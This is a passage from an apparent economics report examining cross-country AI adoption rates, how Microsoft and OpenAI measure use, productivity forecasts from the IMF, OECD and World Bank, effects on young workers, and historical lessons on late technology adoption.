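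Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the North started higher. If use had grown by a tenth in both the North and the South, it would have risen from 22.9% to 25.2% in the North and from 13.1% to 14.4% in the South. The gap would have widened by a point with no change in the ratio. This is nearly what happened in the second half of 2025. Microsoft (2026) reported that adoption had grown nearly twice as fast in the North, which gained 1.8 points against the South's 1.0. Relative to their starting levels, though, the North grew by 7.9% and the South by 7.6%. In the latest quarter, use grew by about 5.2% in the South and 4.7% in the North, but the gap in points still widened.

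The gap in percentage points better measures how many people are missing out on whatever AI offers. For every 100 people of working age, the North now has almost 13 more users than the South. The ratio between the two rates is more useful for judging whether the South is falling further behind in relative terms, and it has stayed roughly the same.

Osborne's warning is about time, which neither figure measures. The South gained 3.1 percentage points in about a year. At that pace, it would reach the North's present level in roughly four years. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take under three. The North's use will have risen by then, but it cannot exceed 100% of the population. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. If two countries follow the same path a few years apart, the gap between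 them can widen for years before it closes. A little over a year of data is too little to tell whether the South is late or will never catch up.

### How OpenAI measures depth

In Microsoft's rate, someone who asks for a few recipes and a programmer who works with AI all day each count as one user. OpenAI tried to measure this difference in the January 2026 report behind Osborne's article. It counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working out an answer, and called the amount per user "thinking capabilities". It included only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, because they all had the same access to reasoning models.

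The typical heavy user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much as the median subscriber. Heavy users used almost three times as much per message, so they must also have sent more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Among the countries OpenAI compared, those at the top used three times as much per subscriber as those at the bottom.

Subscribers on the same plan therefore differ more from one another than countries do. The difference between countries also depends on the task. Users in Singapore, the leading country for coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. For looking up information or making creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead of a typical country. Coding is concentrated in certain jobs, so part of a country's apparent lead in AI may just reflect a larger software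 industry.

Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of thinking capabilities. OpenAI concedes that studying subscribers probably introduces some selection bias, because $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, and subscribers there may use ChatGPT more intensively than the average resident. The effect could be large. In a rich country, one adult in ten might subscribe, many of them for occasional help with emails, while in a poor country one in a thousand might, nearly all of them programmers with foreign clients. The poor country would then rank far higher on use of thinking capabilities per subscriber, even though almost nobody there subscribed.

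Microsoft's estimates suggest that something like this is true of Pakistan. Misra and colleagues put AI use there at about 10% of the working-age population in the first half of 2025, well below the world average of 15%. Pakistan's government could accurately quote OpenAI to show that the country leads the world, or Microsoft to show that it is far behind.

OpenAI argues that its figures understate the overall overhang because they leave out its most expensive subscription and the businesses that build its models into their own software. That may be true of the gap between heavy and typical users, but it doesn't correct the ranking of countries.

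Reasoning tokens also measure how much computation a model did rather than how much its answer was worth. A student who has ChatGPT work through a whole problem set may use more of them than a doctor who asks one good question about a drug. heise online is therefore right to object that such figures cannot show any effect on prosperity. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably both use more features and save more time, so the survey doesn't show that a country would gain by pushing everyone else to use AI in the same way.

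### What workers report

Surveys don't rely on either company's data, but they have their own problems. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, surveyed 16,342 employed people aged 18 to 64 in August and September 2026. Song (2026) reported in *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* that 66.5% of them used generative AI at work, the highest rate among major countries, compared with 43% in the United States.

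*S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) gives a much lower figure from Microsoft, 40.6% in the second quarter. The central bank surveyed only people with jobs, while Microsoft's estimate also includes students, the unemployed and people at home. If about 70% of working-age Koreans are employed, 66.5% of workers is roughly 47% of the age group, before counting anyone who uses AI only outside work. That is still above Microsoft's estimate, but the central bank's survey took place a few months later, and some respondents may have said they use AI after trying it only once or twice.

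South Korea is ahead of the United States in both sources, but the gap is more than 23 points among workers in the survey and under 8 points in the general population in Microsoft's figures. A ministry can therefore be fairly confident of a country's rough position in such a comparison, but it should be wary of setting a target from one source and checking progress with another.

### The United States in 21st place

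American companies make most of the frontier models, but in early 2026 the United States ranked 21st in Microsoft's comparison of countries, with 31.3% of its working-age people using AI. The UAE led with 70.1%, and Spain had 44.2%. In the second quarter the American figure rose to 33.0% and the country still ranked 21st, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT Home, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The American share rose by 1.7 points while the world's rose by 1.0, so the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is accurate about the country's rank but not about its AI use.

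Ranks in the middle of the table mean very little because the method cannot reliably separate countries with such similar estimates. In early 2026, estimated AI use was 31.8% in Taiwan, 31.2% in Denmark, 31.1% in Germany and 31.0% in Poland. The United States had just climbed from 24th to 21st, but an estimate half a point lower would have put it back in 24th. This imprecision cannot explain the much larger gaps between the United States and the leaders, or between the leaders and countries where fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

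The ranking fits poorly with a simple version of Osborne's warning, in which the share of people using AI decides which countries become weaker and poorer. By that measure, the United States would have more to fear than Spain or Hungary. Its rate in the first half of 2025 was 26.3%, less than a percentage point above Jordan's, but few people would conclude that the two economies face similar prospects.

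Supporters of the warning can reasonably reply that it matters who uses AI and for what, since a few million engineers and scientists may do more for a national economy than a large number of casual users. If so, a government can't use Microsoft's ranking to judge whether its country is behind. Supporters can also reasonably reply that any effects on income will take years to appear, but that means nobody can yet say how far a country can lag before it is harmed.

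A country can also earn money from AI that people in other countries use. When a company in Dubai pays for ChatGPT, the UAE's diffusion rate rises, but the revenue goes to California. The rate measures only use, so it leaves out much of what makes the United States strong in AI.

Worldwide, rich countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI use and its income per head, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Most of this must be the effect of wealth on AI use rather than the reverse, because these countries were already rich when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some of the correlation may also come from the method. Microsoft multiplies by an estimate of computer ownership to get its figure for AI use. Since rich countries have more computers, that figure would tend to rise with income even if computer owners everywhere were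 equally likely to use AI.

The link weakens among wealthy countries, most of which fell between 25% and 45% in that analysis. The United States and Denmark were below the level their incomes would predict, and the researchers suggest that public attitudes, education, regulation or how workplaces have adopted AI might explain this.

### What holds use back

People need electricity to get online and an internet connection to use ChatGPT. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, and that the gap widens sharply in countries where income per head is below $20,000. Microsoft's report for early 2026 sets out these stages for each half of the world.

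| Share of the population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| With electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| With internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| With basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Using AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Much of the gap between North and South disappears among people with internet access. About 31% of them use AI in the North, compared with 23% in the South, so the North-to-South ratio drops from 1.79 to 1.30. Among people with basic digital skills, it drops a little further, to 1.23. As a rough estimate, internet access accounts for about half of the difference between North and South, skills for a tenth, and everything else, including price, language and the kinds of work people do, for about a third.

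In some poor countries, people who are online use AI as much as internet users elsewhere. Misra and colleagues estimated that 12% of working-age Zambians used it in the first half of 2025, but 34% of those with internet access did. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access in their study, use among connected people averaged 23%, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. Zambians who are still offline probably won't use AI at the same rate once they connect, because those who got online first are likely to be richer, better educated and more often in cities, and these groups would take up AI early in any country.

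Japan is rich and well connected, yet it ranked only 48th in early 2026, with a diffusion rate of 22.5%. Language explains part of this, because AI models learn mostly from English text and for years worked worse in other languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. By 2025, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Japan's diffusion rate has since begun to rise quickly, reaching 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

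South Korea's rate rose faster, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later, and its rank went from 25th to 12th. Microsoft connects the rise with GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. The evidence is mostly timing, and GPT-5 was also better at many other things. But people in Britain got the same model, and use there grew by only 16% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 43% in South Korea. Britain's higher starting level may explain some of the difference, but better Korean seems a likely reason for much of the rest.

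Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report found that countries where most people speak languages with little written material for training models, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less than other countries, even after allowing for income and internet access.

Price and ease of access also affect AI use. Microsoft researchers detected a sharp rise in use around the world after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. The rise didn't require any government to adopt AI, and the researchers credit the chatbot's accessibility and low cost with drawing in new users.

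### How much a government decides

Osborne addressed his warning to governments, but in the countries that use AI least, adoption is mostly not their decision. Malawi's government cannot choose adoption the way Denmark's can, because many Malawians would first need reliable power and affordable internet. Governments can improve both, but doing so takes decades and money that poor countries lack. They have even less influence over how well AI supports their languages. AI companies decide how much effort to put into each language, and they have little commercial reason to work on Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, because the market is small and poor. Companies like OpenAI therefore bear some of the responsibility for closing the gap in AI use.

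In rich countries the barriers to using AI are lower, but individuals and employers still mostly decide whether to use it. A government can put AI into its own offices, schools and hospitals, pay for training, and change rules that discourage companies from using it, but it cannot easily make people want to use it. If Danes, for example, use AI less than their incomes would predict because they don't trust it, Sunak's point about public confidence fits them better than Osborne's warning does.

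The diffusion rate does not distinguish a Dane who tried AI and gave it up from a Malawian who never had the chance to try it, since neither used it in the period. The Dane can easily start again if the tools improve or her employer asks her to. For the Malawian, the most useful policies would be building power lines and making mobile data cheaper, which Malawi would need even without AI.

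## Does adopting AI make a country richer?

Economists mostly expect AI to make the countries that adopt it richer, but their estimates of the gain differ by a factor of ten. They disagree partly about AI itself. They also have to guess how much the time workers save on single tasks will raise national income, because some of the benefit is lost.

### From saved hours to national income

Suppose an accountant spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI cuts that time by 30%. If she uses the three hours saved to serve more clients, her output rises by about 7.5%. Her firm's productivity rises by less, because some of her colleagues do work that AI cannot speed up, and the firm has to pay for software and training. If many firms do the same, the country's total factor productivity rises, which means it gets more output from the same labour and capital. Income per person should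 then rise too, though it also depends on how many people have jobs and on who receives the profits.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists several experiments that found large productivity gains on single tasks. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant got through 15% more work. People doing simple writing tasks took 40% less time with an early version of ChatGPT, and programmers took 56% less with a coding assistant. But when researchers gave Microsoft's AI assistant to office workers at 66 large firms, they spent only 12% less time on email. Ordinary work includes many tasks that suit AI less well than the ones researchers choose for experiments.

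Saved time may also not increase output. The accountant may work at a gentler pace, which is good for her but adds nothing to national income. Or her reports may pile up waiting for a partner to sign them. To turn faster writing into more business, the firm has to change who does what, and established firms are slow to do that.

Job losses can also stop a firm's productivity gains from making the country richer. If a firm of 100 people uses AI to produce the same output with 90, its output per worker rises by 11%. If the other ten find work elsewhere, the country gains whatever they produce there. If they stay unemployed, the country produces no more than it did before, even though the firm's output per worker has risen.

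### The standard formula

Most forecasts for whole economies start from a simple multiplication:

> productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's value in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI makes the tasks it affects 20% cheaper, and those tasks account for 10% of what an economy spends on production, the economy can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. The theorem works well for small changes but less well for large ones, because very cheap AI would change which tasks people do.

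The first term depends on how much of a country's work AI could help with and how much of that work people use AI for. The table applies the formula to two invented countries. Country A relies on banking and business services, and Country B relies on factories and farms.

| Invented example | Value in tasks AI could help with | Part of those tasks where firms use it | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
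|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Country B | 25% | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Country B, twice the use | 25% | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Country A, little use | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

With equal adoption, Country A gains twice as much as Country B because of what it produces, so Country B has to use AI twice as widely to keep up. Cutting AI use from 40% to 10% of suitable tasks would lower Country A's gain by three percentage points, but Country B's by only one and a half. Osborne's warning therefore applies most strongly to countries like Britain, with large financial and professional sectors, and less to those that rely mainly on farming and manufacturing.

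### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this formula to AI in the United States in 2024. *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), lists his inputs. He estimated that AI could substantially help with tasks making up 20% of the wage bill, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the wage bill. He assumed that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%.

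Multiplying these numbers gives 1.2%. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of production, which roughly halves that figure, so Acemoglu estimated that total factor productivity would rise by 0.66% over ten years, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework with 60% of tasks exposed, 50% of those profitable and a 40% saving, and got 6.8%.

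Progress in AI since then has made Acemoglu's first two inputs too low. His 20% came from judgments about what language models could do in 2023, and he counted a task only if AI could help with more than half of it. AI systems now carry out complex tasks on their own, as the World Bank notes, so many of the tasks he left out would count today. The 23% depends on what AI costs compared with a worker. In early 2025 DeepSeek showed that a capable model could be much cheaper to build than people had assumed, and each fall in price makes AI worth using for more tasks.

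It's harder to say what has happened to the average saving. Newer models are better at the tasks in the early experiments, but as people use AI for harder and more varied work, some of that work will be tasks on which it saves less. If the average saving stays the same, but the exposed share doubles to 40% and the profitable share rises to half, the formula gives 2.9%, more than four times Acemoglu's result. Those two shares are illustrative, but they show why a government should not rely on the 2024 figure when deciding whether AI matters.

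The formula also omits new products and discoveries. If AI helps scientists find a better drug or battery, countries that are slow to adopt AI can benefit too, provided they can buy it.

### Forecasts for different countries

Cerutti and colleagues used the IMF's model of the world economy to estimate how the gains from AI would differ between regions. They started with a high and a low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. They then scaled each by how much of a region's work AI could affect and by how well prepared its countries were, as measured by an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The table shows how much higher they estimated each region's economic output (GDP) would be after ten years than in a world without AI.

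| Region | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Every region ends up richer, though the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries. In another scenario, where poor and emerging countries other than China have limited access to AI technology, their gains are about one percentage point below the high estimate, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising their preparedness to the best level among their peers narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

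Cerutti and colleagues assumed that prepared countries with many office jobs would gain more from AI, so their model was bound to show that they did. Its results are therefore more useful for judging the size of the gains than for ranking regions. The forecast also provides little evidence about adoption itself, because preparedness measures the conditions for using AI, and a well-prepared country can still choose to use it sparingly.

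Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, included adoption in their projections of AI's effect on growth. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) multiplied the average productivity gain measured in experiments, 30%, by the share of tasks that AI can speed up and the share of firms likely to use AI in their core business by 2034. They projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan.

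Adoption accounts for part of the difference. Filippucci and colleagues expect 30% to 60% of American and British firms to use AI in this way by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in Italy and Japan. The mix of industries accounts for much of the rest. The five sectors where AI can help most, which include finance and professional services, produce about a quarter of American output but only around 15% in Italy and Japan. An Italian government could encourage firms to adopt AI faster, but it could not quickly shift the economy from manufacturing to finance, even if it wanted to.

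At the top of both ranges, AI would raise output per worker after ten years by about 14% in the United States and 8% in Italy. Italy would fall behind the United States by more than 5%, but it would still be considerably richer than without AI. At the bottom of the ranges, the difference would be about 2%. Osborne's warning could mean this kind of relative decline, but these estimates give no reason to expect Italian living standards to fall.

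The World Bank extended Acemoglu's method to 52 countries in August 2026. At current adoption rates, it expected AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. It also published scenarios for average potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain, over the 2020s. In these scenarios, AI raises potential growth in advanced economies from 1.2% a year to between 1.3% and 3.6%. In emerging and developing economies, AI raises it from 4.1% to 4.9% in the most optimistic scenario.

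The 3.6% figure is hard to take literally. It is an average for a decade that was already more than half over, so growth in the remaining years would have to be far higher. But the scenarios help show what "falling behind" could mean. Without AI, developing economies would grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than advanced ones. In the IMF's high estimate, AI lowers emerging economies' output relative to the United States by a little over 2% over a decade, which is less than one year of this catching up. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, developing economies' lead in growth shrinks to 1.3 points a year, so they would take more than twice as long to close the same gap.

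### What has happened inside firms

Forecasts depend on assumptions about adoption and savings, so evidence from firms that already use AI is a useful check on them. Two large studies from early 2026 seem to disagree.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Firms that adopt AI may have been better run all along, so simply comparing them with other firms could overstate AI's effect. The researchers therefore assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, which the European firm's management could not have influenced. They found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%, and they found no sign that firms were replacing workers in the short run. Medium and large firms got most of the benefit, and investment in software, data and training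 mattered a great deal.

Under this method, anything else that raised productivity in the same kinds of firms on both sides of the Atlantic would still look like an effect of AI. The results cover 2019 to 2024, and ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022, so much of the AI in the study must have been older kinds, such as software that forecasts demand.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the NBER's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About 70% of the firms had adopted AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years.

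One possible reason is that the executives surveyed used AI so little. More than two-thirds used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI saves 30% of the time a task would otherwise take, that much use frees up well under an hour a week. Executives would also struggle to notice a gain of 1% or 2% among everything else that affects a firm's results, whereas a statistical study of thousands of company accounts can detect it. The two findings are therefore compatible if the gains at most firms have been small.

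The same executives were more hopeful about the next three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from employing fewer people, and the country would benefit from that half only if the people these firms no longer needed found other work. Employees at these firms instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

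Forecasts like these depend heavily on who is asked and how. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, American firms thought that AI would most likely raise their output by 7% in three years if they kept the same number of workers, five times the productivity gain that Yotzov and colleagues recorded. A third survey, of 750 American finance chiefs, implied that AI had already raised output per worker in finance and high-skill services by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. AI should help these industries most, so the average for the whole economy was probably lower.

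### Have countries that use more AI grown faster?

National figures offer only hints so far. The World Bank cites a study that found American output per worker outside farming was 2.2% higher in 2026 than forecasters had expected in January 2020. The study attributed the difference, about a third of a percentage point a year, to AI. If the study is right, AI has already raised American productivity by more than Acemoglu expected in a decade, although his figure excludes the effect of extra investment in equipment. But the January 2020 forecasts did not account for the pandemic, which closed offices, pushed businesses online and moved millions of people into new jobs. The effect of AI is very hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

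Researchers have not yet shown that using more AI has made countries grow faster. Countries that use more AI probably grow more slowly on average, because rich countries use AI most and usually grow more slowly than poor ones, but that would not show that AI slows growth. A positive correlation among rich countries would be equally weak evidence that AI speeds growth, since a country with good schools and well-run firms would probably adopt AI early and grow quickly even without it.

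The economic effect of using AI is also hard to separate from the effect of supplying the hardware for it. Of the 20 countries where the largest share of internet users used ChatGPT, eight were also among the 20 biggest exporters of goods that go into AI systems, such as chips and electronics. Demand for those goods has soared as companies build data centres. If South Korea grows faster, for example, it may be because other countries are buying its memory chips rather than because Koreans use AI at work.

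*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses a better design. It covers 16 industries in 56 economies and combines how much each industry relies on thinking and knowledge with how ready each country is to adopt new technology. If AI is raising growth, banks and software firms should be growing faster than farms and mines, and the gap should be wider in countries that are readier for AI. Comparing industries within a country removes the effect of anything that affects the whole economy equally, such as a recession. The design still can't isolate the effect of adoption, because good infrastructure and skilled workers would help banks and software firms even without AI.

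Growth figures may not show for years whether adopting AI makes a country richer. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, a few years of data will not reliably distinguish that from the effects of energy prices, trade disputes and elections. A government deciding now has to rely mainly on evidence from tasks and firms, which suggests real but modest gains so far.

### Developing economies and the 16.2%

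The World Bank presented its August 2026 report as good news for poor countries. Its press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), said AI could "meaningfully" raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in high-income countries. Only 4.5% of jobs in developing economies were at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones.

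The report words the first claim more cautiously. It calls the 16.2% of jobs "amenable to being complemented by AI", meaning AI could help with some of the work. Researchers produced the figure by dividing occupations into tasks and judging which tasks AI could do. They did not observe anyone becoming more productive, and the measure does not account for whether a worker has a computer or an internet connection. The task descriptions also come partly from Poland, where a clerk or shopkeeper may spend the day differently from one in Kenya.

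The gain depends on how many workers use AI. By a rough calculation, national output would rise by 2.4% if AI raised output in all of the 16.2% of jobs by 15%, as it did for the customer-support agents, and if these jobs produced average value. If only one in five of these workers used it, the gain would be about 0.5%. About one in five firms use AI chatbots in the six developing countries that the World Bank surveyed, compared with about one in three in the United States. The share of workers who use AI may be even lower, because the survey covered only registered firms with at least five employees, and more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed.

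Rich and poor countries therefore have similar potential gains, but rich countries are expected to gain more. The World Bank, which does not sell AI products, attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity benefits to wider adoption in advanced economies. This is good evidence for the main part of Osborne's warning. It supports the claim that poor countries will forgo income if they use AI less, though they may have little choice about it.

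Using AI does not guarantee a gain either. In Kenya, researchers gave small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while struggling ones did worse. The weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it did not fit their business, whereas the stronger ones asked for more specific advice and carried it out better. A country that measured adoption by counting users would have recorded both groups as successes.

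Disruption may also arrive before the benefits. According to a background study for the report by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, described in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those it could help are not. So in a poor country, a bank clerk in the capital might lose work to AI before a rural nurse has the internet connection she needs to use it.

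### Gains that go abroad

A country can produce more because of AI without keeping all of the extra income. Suppose a firm uses a foreign AI service to produce an extra $100 of services a month and pays the supplier $30. GDP rises by $70, because it excludes what the country's firms buy from abroad. If the supplier runs the service from a data centre inside the country, more of the $30 counts towards GDP. But the supplier's profit still belongs to its foreign owners, so national income, which measures what residents earn, excludes it. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could therefore report a larger gain in GDP than its residents receive in income.

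At present prices, the payments are small for a rich country. OpenAI lists a price of $15 a month for American government users, or $180 a year. If a worker produces $40,000 a year, a rise in output of less than half a percent covers this cost, and the employer or its customers keep any gain beyond that. If a worker produces $3,000 a year, output would have to rise by 6% before the country gained anything. Poor countries therefore benefit more from free chatbots and small, cheap models than from the subscriptions that make sense in rich countries.

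How the gain is divided in future depends on competition. While several companies offer similar models, none can charge much more than its costs, and users keep most of the benefit. A supplier whose customers cannot easily leave could take a large part of it. Forecasts often leave out how the gain is divided. The IMF model, for example, does not include foreign ownership, so its GDP figures cannot show how much of the gain residents would keep.

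Countries can also earn money from AI by exporting the goods that go into AI systems. Low- and middle-income countries supply more than a third of the world's exports of these goods, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. A Malaysian chip factory earns money from AI whether or not Malaysian offices use it. For some countries, this income may matter more in the next few years than their own adoption of AI.

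### Young workers

People starting their careers may lose out as others gain from AI. Junior staff often do the research, first drafts and simple code that AI does best, so a firm can save money by hiring fewer of them, without dismissing anyone. The World Bank reports several studies that found job losses concentrated among groups such as university graduates in entry-level jobs, software developers and clerical workers. AI's effect on total employment in rich countries is still disputed.

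Much of the evidence comes from online job advertisements. A 2026 study of 84 economies found that after ChatGPT's release, firms in high-income countries advertised noticeably fewer jobs that AI can replace. In poorer countries the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In China, a study of advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found that the arrival of generative AI reduced their number, most of all for entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers. In South Asia, monthly advertisements fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace.

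Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to employment. Firms post fewer when interest rates rise or after a hiring boom, and the technology industry faced both at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The studies try to allow for this by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, but young programmers were exposed to both AI and the end of the boom. Aldasoro and colleagues found no fall in employment at firms that adopted AI, though a firm could keep the same number of staff and still hire fewer beginners.

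If the effect is real, it would reduce a country's gains from adopting AI. A graduate who spends two years out of work produces nothing and may earn less for years afterwards. Firms that stop training juniors may run short of experienced staff later. The damage could be worst where graduates already struggle to find work. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25%, and several, including Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, have been building service exports that depend on educated young workers.

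Adopting AI slowly protects only some of a country's jobs. The World Bank finds less disruption where firms use less AI, but some jobs depend on firms abroad. Call centres and similar businesses employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, many of them serving American companies. If those companies, such as banks, use AI to do the work instead, Filipino workers could lose their income even if nobody in the Philippines uses it. The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. On one large online platform for freelancers, work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies have found no effect on outsourcing, or even an increase as AI makes the workers more productive.

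## What does a country lose by adopting later than others?

Earlier technologies offer some evidence on whether late adopters of AI could catch up, a question Osborne did not address. Countries adopted steamships, electricity and telephones at very different times, and economists have estimated how much the late adopters lost.

### How late earlier technologies arrived

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, took to reach 166 countries. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

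Few countries recorded when people there started using a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew later. In their model, use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a country whose curve is still steep when another's has flattened probably started later. For example, an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), uses the growth of each country's fleet of engine-powered merchant ships to estimate starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave usable results for about two-thirds of the cases with enough data.

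Delays in adopting new technologies have become much shorter. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet.

Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to when they adopted technologies. In their model, each year of delay costs about 2% of income, roughly a year's normal growth in a rich country. A country that adopted every technology ten years later than the United States would be about 18% poorer. This doesn't prove that the delay caused the poverty, because a corrupt or unstable government could both delay the building of railways and keep a country poor in other ways.

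AI is only one technology. If it brought gains as large as OECD economists projected for the United States and Britain, a country three years behind would be 1% to 4% poorer than if it had kept pace. If it later caught up, the gap would close, but it would not recover the income it had missed.

### Date of first use and depth of use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated when a technology arrived in a country from how much the country then used it (depth of use). The table gives some of their estimates, with depth converted from logarithms. The depth measure adjusts for the country's income and when it began using the technology.

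| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay in years | Depth of use in the average country, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

Adoption delays shrank, and faster in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in depth of use between the West and other countries widened. Individual technologies vary a lot, but across all 25, depth of use outside the West fell relative to the West by about 0.5% for each later year of invention. Relative depth of use was therefore about 40% lower for a technology invented in 1950 than for one invented in 1850.

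Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, differences in adoption delay and depth of use together produced about 75% of the widening of this gap. Delays accounted for half of the divergence that the model produced in the nineteenth century, while depth of use drove it in the twentieth. If non-Western countries had kept the relative depth they started with, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

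Depth can also be measured in years. In 1994, Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) made this comparison for ten technologies in 185 countries and found that many countries trailed the United States by several decades or more.

This history supports a warning about how deeply countries use AI more than one about when they first use it. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT soon after its release, so differences in first use are already small. A country can have its first AI-assisted hospital within months of everyone else and still gain little if its other hospitals never use AI. So Osborne's January article, which was partly about how intensively people use AI, has more historical support than his speech in Delhi.

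OpenAI's per-subscriber figures cannot show which countries are behind in this sense, though, because Comin and Mestieri measure a whole country's use of a technology, such as its total number of computers.

Comin and Mestieri could not explain why depth of use diverged. Geography has not changed, and they note that institutions have become more similar in quality across countries, so neither is an obvious cause. Their work gives governments a reason to aim for deeper use of new technologies, but it doesn't identify how to achieve it.

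### The advantages of coming late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the best-known case for latecomers in his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. Because Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain, they could borrow machines and methods that British firms had already paid to develop. They could build the newest kind of steelworks straight away, while British owners still had money tied up in old ones. Gerschenkron argued that the further behind a country was when it began to industrialise, the faster it could grow.

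He did not think latecomers gained this advantage automatically. They needed a great deal of capital at once, which large banks supplied in Germany and the state supplied in Russia, at a heavy cost to the peasants it taxed. The advantage went to countries that had built an institution able to use it.

A late adopter of AI could benefit in a similar way. A health ministry that starts in 2029 can copy the hospitals where AI worked and avoid the products that others bought and abandoned. But it still needs people who can judge which uses of AI are worth copying, and some of that knowledge comes only from using AI.

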